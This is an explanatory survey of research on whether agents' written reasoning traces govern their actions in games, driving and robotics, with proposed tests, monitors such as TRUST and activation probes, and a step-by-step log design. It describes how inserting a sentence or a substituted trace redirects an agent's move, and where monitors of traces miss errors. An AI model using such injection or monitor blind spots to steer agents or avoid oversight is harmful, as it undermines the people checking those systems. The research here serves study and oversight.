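Driving and robot models usually write a short trace and act on it immediately. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied much longer traces, with a median of 1,480 tokens. Their agent is a language model that moves one square at a time through a small text-based grid world, where it has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal.

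The researchers combined the situation from one decision with the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from another, where the agent had chosen a different move. They then made the model choose a move immediately. Across 396 such pairs, at all three lengths, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that had followed the borrowed reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made in that situation.

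Adding a single sentence to the reasoning could also change the agent's move. The researchers interrupted the agent's reasoning and inserted a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct. When the agent had assigned a probability below 70% to the move it would otherwise have made, it always switched to the suggested move. At 95% or above, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence of similar form changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases.

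Okcu and colleagues also stopped the reasoning at many points, without adding any suggestion, and asked for a move each time. In half of the decisions, the model's preferred move no longer changed after 49% of the trace. When the text contained a clear conclusion, the preference had almost always settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier. Someone reading the second half of such a trace may see the agent weigh its options after it has, in practice, already chosen.

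The early part of the trace still seemed to affect the choice, since the model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling. The later text could also have changed the outcome if it had raised a new problem. It's unknown whether a model also settles on an action partway through a 37-token thought in a game, but a test could stop the thought after every few words and measure the next action.

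In some cases, the model had the right information but did not act on it. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still walked into it. It is unclear whether more reasoning about the wall would have helped, since the model had already reported it.

The closest evidence from a conventional game comes from *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which language models played four-in-a-row on a board described in text. The study extracted the moves and replies that the models considered in 9,696 reasoning traces and compared ways of predicting the move each model chose.

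The best predictions of the models' moves came from looking only at the position immediately after each candidate move. On turns where only one method was right, this one was right 1,236 times and one that used the full lookahead was right 512 times. A trace can therefore influence a model's choice, but the models mostly didn't use what they wrote about positions several moves ahead. Removing selected paragraphs from the traces supported the same conclusion.

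### Why replacing a trace can mislead

Most of these experiments give the agent a reasoning trace it would be unlikely to write in that situation. If the agent changes its action, the text can override the picture, but this doesn't show that the agent's own trace decided its ordinary actions.

An invented example makes the difference clear. A boar charges from the right, and the agent dodges left with these probabilities:

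| Trace | Chance of dodging left |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Its own: "A boar is charging from the right, so I'll dodge left" | 97% |
| Substituted: "The road is clear, so I'll keep running" | 20% |

In normal play, the agent would almost always have dodged based on the frame alone, without writing anything. Its own trace raised the chance of dodging by only two percentage points. Substituting the wrong trace lowered the chance by 77 points, but this doesn't prove that the text determines the action in normal play.

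A language model can become less likely to follow a wrong argument and still benefit from its own reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested a model on text-based household tasks, where it had to choose between two actions after researchers inserted a plausible argument for the wrong one. The original model followed the argument in 81.75% of cases, compared with 28.25% after training in judging actions. The trained model still used its own reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75% without it. If the researchers had measured only how often the model followed a wrong argument, they might have concluded that reasoning had become less important to it.

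Removing the trace can also give misleading results. If the agent takes the same action without it, the trace wasn't necessary, but the agent may still have relied on it when present. An agent that has always acted with a plan in its record may also behave strangely when the record is empty. Researchers should therefore test several versions of the trace, including ones the agent could plausibly have written itself.

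### A test for a hybrid game agent

No published study appears to have run a trace intervention on a hybrid game agent such as Lumine or Game-TARS. The filter that the Game-TARS developers applied to candidate thoughts comes close, but they used it to select training data, not to test the finished agent. The studies of driving and robots show what a proper test would need.

The test would start at a critical transition, such as just after a lever has opened a gate. The researchers would save the game, let the agent write its reasoning, and then reload that moment several times with different text in place of the reasoning.

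| Trace in the copy | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The agent's own, reinserted | Whether the procedure itself changes anything |
| A paraphrase of the agent's own | Whether the meaning matters or only the wording |
| None | Whether the agent needed its trace here |
| A trace with another goal | Whether text can redirect the agent |

The trace with another goal should come from a real run in which the agent was in the same place but heading elsewhere, such as back to a merchant. Both destinations must be reachable, as the goals are in LIBERO-Goal. Otherwise the agent may ignore the text because it makes no sense. ORION's response to a repeated word suggests also testing the agent's own trace with its words shuffled.

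Everything except the reasoning text has to stay the same across copies of the agent. Lumine clears its recent frames when it writes a new trace, so the researchers should give every copy the same frames. The copies should also act after the same delay, because otherwise the one without a trace will act sooner.

The copy without a new plan can be set up in two ways. Keeping Lumine's previous reasoning trace, as on an ordinary step where it acts without new reasoning, shows what the new plan adds. Deleting that trace as well shows how much Lumine depends on having any plan at all. The test could include both versions, but the one with no plan would be less like normal play.

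One action isn't enough to judge the effect. The trace stays in Lumine's record as its memory of the plan, so a difference may appear only when the screen no longer shows what to do. The researchers could follow each copy for 25 steps, or five seconds, which is about how long one of Lumine's plans normally lasts, and prevent it from writing a new trace during that time.

The researchers could show every copy of the agent the same recorded frames and compare the probabilities of its next actions, which isolates the effect of the text. They could also let each copy play on. This would show the practical result, but small differences would grow, since an agent that turns slightly further sees a different picture at the next step. Lumine's actions are long strings with many harmless variations, so it would be better to compare which destinations the copies head for than whether they press exactly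 the same keys.

Suppose the test gives these invented results for the share of copies heading for the gate:

| Trace | First step | After 2 seconds | After 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 90% | 92% | 94% |
| Paraphrase | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| None, with the lever plan still in place | 86% | 70% | 48% |
| Return to the merchant | 75% | 30% | 12% |

At the first step, the agent's own trace barely matters, because the gate is opening in front of the agent. After five seconds, the trace nearly doubles the share of copies still going the right way. A test that stopped after one action would have missed almost all of this effect. The paraphrase works as well as the original trace, so the effect seems to come from the trace's meaning.

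If the copies without a trace had instead stayed near 90% while the merchant trace still redirected the agent, the conclusion would be that written reasoning can control the agent's action, but that the agent didn't need its own trace at that transition.

After the five seconds, the researchers could let the agent write again. An agent that had been heading for the merchant might notice the open gate and return to its original goal, or it might copy the merchant goal into its next trace and keep going. Copying the goal would mean that one wrong trace can affect play for much longer than the trace lasts.

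The test needs many different transitions, because a hundred copies of the gate would give a precise result for that gate but little information about ambushes or forks. Trinh and colleagues treated their ten tasks as ten observations for this reason, even though they had 600 attempts per condition. The sample should also include quiet moments, because choosing only dramatic ones could exaggerate how much the text usually matters.

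Even if changing the written reasoning strongly affects the agent's action, the stated reason may not be the real one. A trace such as "The bridge is out, so I'll turn back" may make the agent turn back whether or not the bridge influenced its choice. Testing the stated reason therefore requires changing the bridge's condition in the game as well as the text.

Foutter and colleagues did something similar for driving. They added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to pictures of 66 road scenes and checked whether both the reasoning and the planned path responded. Alpamayo 1.5's text responded appropriately in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%, but both responded, with the path following from the text, in only 4.6%. A model trained to keep its observations, reasoning and actions consistent reached 7.6%. The difference is about two scenes, so it is only weak evidence that the training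 helped.

Games make this kind of test easier because researchers can change the game world instead of editing a picture. They could repair the bridge in a copy of the saved game and let the agent write a new trace. If the agent still turned back, the broken bridge probably wasn't the reason.

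## What an observer can learn from the traces

An observer trying to work out why a hybrid agent did something has little text to go on. In a log of Lumine's 56-minute run through the opening act, a typical stretch would contain a sentence or two about following a quest marker, then about 27 action strings, then another plan. Trinh and colleagues point out that developers offer written reasoning as a means of oversight because people can read and edit it. With a hybrid agent, the observer also has to interpret the steps where the agent wrote nothing.

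### Steps without a new trace

Suppose an agent writes "I'll cross the field to the farmhouse" and then holds W for four seconds. The simplest explanation is that the plan still fits and the agent is carrying it out, but the agent may also have missed a critical transition, such as a message sending the player somewhere else. The key presses would be the same in both cases, so the observer needs the frames to tell them apart.

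At other steps, the agent does something the plan doesn't explain. It may be reacting sensibly to the frame, such as by jumping a fence, which needs no new plan. It may also have drifted from the plan without replacing it. Tan and colleagues saw such drift in the version of Lumine that follows written instructions. With three slimes to defeat, it sometimes defeated two and wandered off. A single action away from the farmhouse could be either a reaction or drift, and the observer has to watch the next few seconds to tell which.

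An action log doesn't show why an agent pressed nothing. In Black Myth: Wukong, a game with realistic graphics that the agent Lumine had never trained on, Lumine mistook ordinary scenery for a cutscene and waited for it to end. In the log, this looks the same as correctly waiting for a door to open.

Developers can also record the probability that Lumine gave to the thought marker at every step, which provides another clue. If it was 30% and Lumine acted directly, the lack of a trace was partly due to chance. If it was 0.1%, the model treated the step as routine, though the plan may still have been out of date.

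With Game-TARS, which keeps many old thoughts in its record, the observer also has to work out which of them is guiding the action.

### Lumine's audit of its traces

Tan and colleagues checked the traces that two versions of Lumine wrote while completing the opening act.

| Version | Traces | Error rate | Faulty traces (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With recent frames | 593 | 8.8% | 52 |
| Current frame only | 708 | 14.0% | 99 |

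The traces aren't independent observations, because an agent that writes something false may build on it in the next trace. If they were independent, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (two-sided p of about 0.003).

Tan and colleagues sorted the errors into six types. The examples below are invented, except the one for self-contradiction, which paraphrases one of Lumine's traces.

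| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual misrepresentation | The agent describes something that isn't there, or misreads its health or stamina | It reports a chest where there is only a rock |
| Premature completion | It treats an unfinished goal as finished | It writes that all the torches are lit when one is still dark |
| Causal misjudgment | It expects an action to have an effect that it won't have | It plans to break open a gate that needs a key |
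| Self-contradiction | The trace conflicts with itself | It writes that it closed the task menu earlier, and so did not close it |
| Instruction unfollowing | The action contradicts the trace | It writes "I'll go left" and turns right |
| Linguistic collapse | The text is unreadable | It writes a string of unrelated words |

Perceptual misrepresentation was the most common error in both versions, followed by premature completion. Linguistic collapse appeared only in the version that sees a single frame.

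Only one of these error types, instruction unfollowing, is a mismatch between the text and the action. In most of the others, the agent is wrong about the game but may act in line with its mistake. An observer who compares only the traces with the actions would therefore miss the most common errors.

Faulty traces did not always lead to failure. The version with recent frames finished the act despite about 52 of them. If those lasted as long as the other traces, Lumine spent about five of the 56 minutes with a faulty trace in its record. It may still have succeeded because its actions also depend on the frames, and because a new trace usually replaced the faulty one within seconds. So an error in the log shortly before a failure may have caused it, but an observer can't assume that it did.

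The audit can't count traces that Lumine should have written but didn't. For example, Lumine fell off a platform and never wrote a plan to use the game's guidance, but this omission didn't raise the error rate.

The traces were also less accurate outside the part of the story covered by Lumine's reasoning data. They remained fairly precise for conversations, menus, ordinary navigation and combat, but were less reliable for unfamiliar puzzles and mechanisms, such as a wall of wind. Lumine relied more on its low-level control in these cases, which are also the ones an observer would most want explained.

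Some errors barely matter to a human reader. In Wuthering Waves, Lumine used the Genshin Impact names "Hilichurls" for the monsters and "Amber" for a girl in red. Someone who knows both games can easily tell what the names refer to, but an automatic checker might count each one as a false description.

### Better driving without better reasoning

Foutter and colleagues tested whether an agent's traces become more trustworthy as its performance improves. They compared a driving model from the Alpamayo family before and after reinforcement learning, using 200 road scenes.

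An annotator looked at each scene alongside the text from both versions and judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers also measured which version planned a path closer to the one the real car had taken, with separate measurements for error to the side and error along the road.

Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The sideways error fell most reliably where the reasoning had improved, but it also fell where the reasoning had got worse and where neither the old nor the new reasoning fitted the scene. When the old and new reasoning were of similar quality, the error along the road fell by similar amounts whether or not the reasoning fitted the scene.

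The 200 scenes are divided into six groups, so some comparisons rest on few scenes, and Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive. An observer has to check the reasoning text itself, because a better score isn't enough reason to trust it more.

### Five consistency checks and a critic

Foutter and colleagues then trained their own driving model to write in a fixed structure that is easier to check. The model describes the scene, justifies its next action, names a manoeuvre, and finally plots a path. They checked five links between these parts. The failures in the table are invented.

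| Link | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Picture and scene description | There is a cyclist ahead, but the model describes an empty road |
| Scene description and justification | The model describes an empty road, then justifies slowing down for a cyclist |
| Justification and manoeuvre | It justifies stopping, then names "lane change left" |
| Manoeuvre and path | It names "stop", but the path carries on |
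| Justification and path | It justifies slowing down, but the path speeds up |

The last link is needed because a manoeuvre can be vague. "Lane keeping" fits a path at any speed, so a model could output reasoning for braking, the label "lane keeping" and an accelerating path without breaking the fourth link. The output counts as consistent only if all five links hold.

To check these links automatically, the researchers trained a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. They collected 40,000 examples, split equally among four sources: annotated drives, the driving model's own output, examples with parts mechanically swapped, and examples with errors planted by a language model. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the links. On a sample of 100 traces, its labels matched those of the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link.

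Pinocchio learned to reproduce Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 87%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent examples, so a critic can't score well by always giving the more common answer. Pinocchio was best at comparing the justification with the manoeuvre, at 94%, and worst at comparing the scene description with the justification, at 78%.

The researchers then used the critic in reinforcement learning. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward was:

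reward = −(path error) + sum over the five links of log(critic's probability that the link holds)

Because of the logarithm, one clear failure lowers the sum sharply. If the critic gives all five links a probability of 90%, the sum is about −0.53. If one of them drops to 10%, the sum falls to about −2.72, and the model can't easily make up for that by doing slightly better on the other four.

The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. Every model started from the one in the first row.

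| Further training | All five links hold | Description fits the picture | Path fits the justification | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for path accuracy | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for reasoning that matches an expert's | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% | 4.28 m |
| Reward from the critic | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% | 4.32 m |

Rewarding path accuracy alone made the output more consistent, so performance and reasoning aren't completely separate. But the gain came mostly from paths that matched the text more often, and the descriptions of the road hardly improved.

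The critic raised overall consistency by another 18 percentage points but also increased path error by about 4%. It was most useful for making the path follow the text. The model rewarded for matching an expert's reasoning described the scene more accurately, so the better choice depends on whether the observer cares more about what the model sees or what it will do.

Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final results. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to match Gemini's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

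### Why a consistent trace may not be the real reason

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass every check and still choose its action in a way its trace doesn't describe. For example, an agent that goes left at a fork because most players in its training data did might write that it is following a quest marker. If the marker is there, all five links hold, even though the agent had already chosen to go left for another reason.

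An agent that uses the marker and one that ignores it could produce the same log, so no check of the log alone could tell them apart. Only an intervention, such as moving the marker, could do that. For example, ORION's stated intentions usually matched its driving, even though the meaning of its text didn't control how it drove.

Foutter and colleagues also argue that reasoning that produces the action must pass all five checks. This holds only if the agent makes no mistakes. An agent might see a chest that isn't there, write that it will open the chest, and walk towards it because of what it wrote. The trace fails the first check even though it gives the true reason for the walk. Foutter and colleagues overlook this case because they assume that a description the model produces from the picture will match the picture.

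False traces can be very useful for finding out why an agent failed. If the agent Lumine writes that quest tracking is on when it is off, the trace is wrong about the game, but it explains why Lumine closed the menu.

### TRUST: catching errors while the agent writes

Karnik and colleagues applied a steering method called TRUST (Token-level Reward for Utility-Steered Chain-of-Thought) to a driving model and a robot arm. As the agent writes its trace, a second model uses the same picture and the text so far to estimate the probability that the finished trace will be correct. This allows TRUST to intervene before the agent acts.

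To train this second model for driving, the researchers sampled six traces for each scene and kept the scenes where the traces contradicted one another. If one trace described a stopped van in the car's lane and another a clear lane, at least one had to be wrong. Claude Opus 5 then marked each trace correct only if it fitted the picture and proposed suitable behaviour. This produced 49,303 training traces. Every position in a trace received the label of the whole trace, so the model learned to predict the final verdict from the first few words onwards.

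When the predicted probability falls below a threshold, TRUST takes the ten most likely next tokens, scores the text as it would continue with each one, and changes their probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × (token's score − average score))

The formula uses ∝ ("proportional to") because the results have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The score is the log-odds that a trace is correct, log(p / (1 − p)), and β, which was 15 for driving, sets how strongly TRUST steers.

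Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 80% and 20% to two candidate tokens. TRUST estimates a 47.5% chance of a correct trace after the first and 52.5% after the second, which gives scores of about −0.1 and +0.1. After the adjustment, the second token has a probability of about 83%. At this setting, a small difference in the estimates can reverse which token the agent favors.

On 730 driving traces, TRUST agreed with the judge 88.9% of the time. It caught 86.4% of the incorrect traces and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the correct ones. Because most traces were correct, about 27% of its warnings were false alarms.

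| Method | Correct traces | Incorrect traces repaired | Correct traces spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.9% | – | – |
| Best of four complete traces | 85.9% | 46.0% | 1.4% |
| TRUST | 90.0% | 76.1% | 5.6% |

In the middle row, the same second model picks the best of four finished traces. This method spoils fewer correct traces, but it can't help when all four are wrong. A different judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was stricter on a sample of 100 scenes. It judged 67.8% of traces correct before steering and 79.5% after, and by its verdicts TRUST caught only 71.2% of the errors.

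Steering clearly reduced collisions only on the 300 hardest drives. Over all 888 drives, the collision rate fell from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance. TRUST also made the driving model take about 81% longer per step.

On the robot arm, even corrected traces predicted the robot's next action poorly. Without steering, the robot stated an intention to grasp or release something in about 81% of its traces. The gripper then moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of those cases, moved in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and made no detectable movement in the rest. With TRUST, it moved in the stated direction in 14.0% of cases and in the opposite direction in 10.4%. Some of the intentions may have concerned a later movement, but when the robot wrote that it would release an object, its gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

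### Monitoring direct actions

TRUST scores text as the agent writes it, so it has nothing to score when a hybrid agent acts without reasoning first. To cover those steps, it would have to compare the agent's last trace with the current frame and estimate whether the plan still fits. Its training data would need to pair each trace with frames from the next few seconds, including many in which a task had just ended or a danger had appeared.

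The monitor would also need a different way to intervene, because there are no words to steer. If the old plan no longer fits, the system could force the agent to start a new thought. The monitor would then estimate the chance that the plan is stale, which is the estimate a good switch requires. To catch a wrong action under a sound plan, it would also have to read the action string. During play, all this would have to fit into Lumine's 200 ms cycle, but an observer studying a recording has no such deadline.

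Another approach ignores the text altogether. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, monitored a robot model by reading its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing an action. They trained a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of those numbers, to estimate how much of a task remains. The training data contained only successful attempts, so nobody had to label failures. The warning score is:

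score = estimated share of the task remaining − share that normally remains at this time

Suppose a task usually takes 20 seconds. After 10 seconds, half of it should remain. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is the difference, 0.3. The system raises an alarm if the score is above its threshold.

In simulation, a failed attempt had a higher peak score than a successful one about 91% of the time. Telling failed moments from normal ones was harder, at about 79%. The paper reports an average of 78% for individual moments on a real robot arm, but its scores for the six tasks average 72%. The score for pouring coffee beans was only 26%, far worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a small spill may barely change the model's activations.

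The probe takes only 0.026 ms, so it would be fast enough to use in a game, but its warnings can come late. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of successful attempts, it caught 19% of failures by the halfway point of an attempt and 64% by the end.

The method also needs to know how long a task normally takes. That is a reasonable requirement for putting a knife in a bowl, but a player in an open world may take longer simply because they stopped to fight or open a chest. A game version would probably work best for short subtasks, such as reaching a visible gate. It could show that the agent has fallen behind, but not what the agent was trying to do.

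### A record for each step

A practical log would have one row for every decision step, with the following information:

- the probability the model gave to opening a thought
- the trace in force, meaning the latest one the model can still read, and its age
- the action
- a flag if the trace and the action disagree

Each row of the trace should mark any thought that a timer forced, because the model didn't choose to write it. For an agent like Game-TARS, the row should also list every old thought still in the model's input.

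*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) compared the written reasoning with the planned path in 150 outputs from the driving model Alpamayo 1.5. Human annotators first set aside 50 traces as unreliable, mostly because they didn't fit the scene. In 26 of the other 100, the planned path didn't match the reasoning. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%). These numbers are small, but they suggest that mismatches are worth checking.

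An automatic judge needs context to spot these mismatches. With only the path's coordinates, it could mistake an ordinary bend in the road for a lane change. Giving Claude Opus 5.5 the path's position relative to the lane cut its false alarms from 15 to 4, and it found 21 of the 26 mismatches. In a game, a turn of 92 units to the right could mean leaving the route or following it around a corner, so the judge needs the frames or the direction of the destination to tell which.

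Checking several steps together can also make alarms more accurate. In a test with a smaller judge, Yu and colleagues raised an alarm only after two flags in a row. This increased the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches found from 88% to 60%. Two steps might be too few for Lumine, where they last only 0.4 seconds and a dodge can take longer.

The record below covers five steps from an invented stretch of play. The agent needs a key.

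| Time | On screen | Chance of a thought | Trace in force | Age | Action | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | A guard explains that the miller has the key | 64% | New: "The miller has the key. I'll cross the bridge to the mill." | 0 s | Turns towards the bridge | No |
| 2.0 s | The bridge is clear | 1% | The same | 2.0 s | Runs across the bridge | No |
| 3.4 s | A barrel rolls towards the character | 4% | The same | 3.4 s | Jumps aside | Yes |
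| 6.0 s | A message: the miller has gone to the market | 12% | The same | 6.0 s | Runs towards the mill | No |
| 9.2 s | The mill is empty | 58% | New: "I have the key now. I'll take it back to the guard." | 0 s | Turns back to the bridge | No |

The first two steps are routine. At 3.4 seconds, the agent's jump aside is flagged because the plan doesn't mention it, but the barrel explains it. If the agent were still heading away from the mill two seconds later, repeated flags would suggest that it had drifted from its plan.

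At 6.0 seconds, the agent misses a critical transition. The miss isn't flagged because the action matches the trace, though both are out of date. Apart from the frame itself, the only hint is the 12% chance that the agent would write a thought, much higher than on the clear bridge. If the message stayed up for a second and the chance remained 12% at all five steps, the agent had a 53% chance of writing no thought (0.88^5). The developers would then know that the model had partly detected the change, and that a lower threshold for reasoning might have caught it. If the chance had stayed at 1%, they would need to teach the model to recognise such messages.

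At 9.2 seconds, the agent writes that it has a key it never received, which is a premature completion. The agent then turns back, which is consistent with that false belief, so the log again shows no flag. To catch this error, the log needs a second check that compares each new trace with the frame, as TRUST does, and a link to the video so that a person can look for the key.
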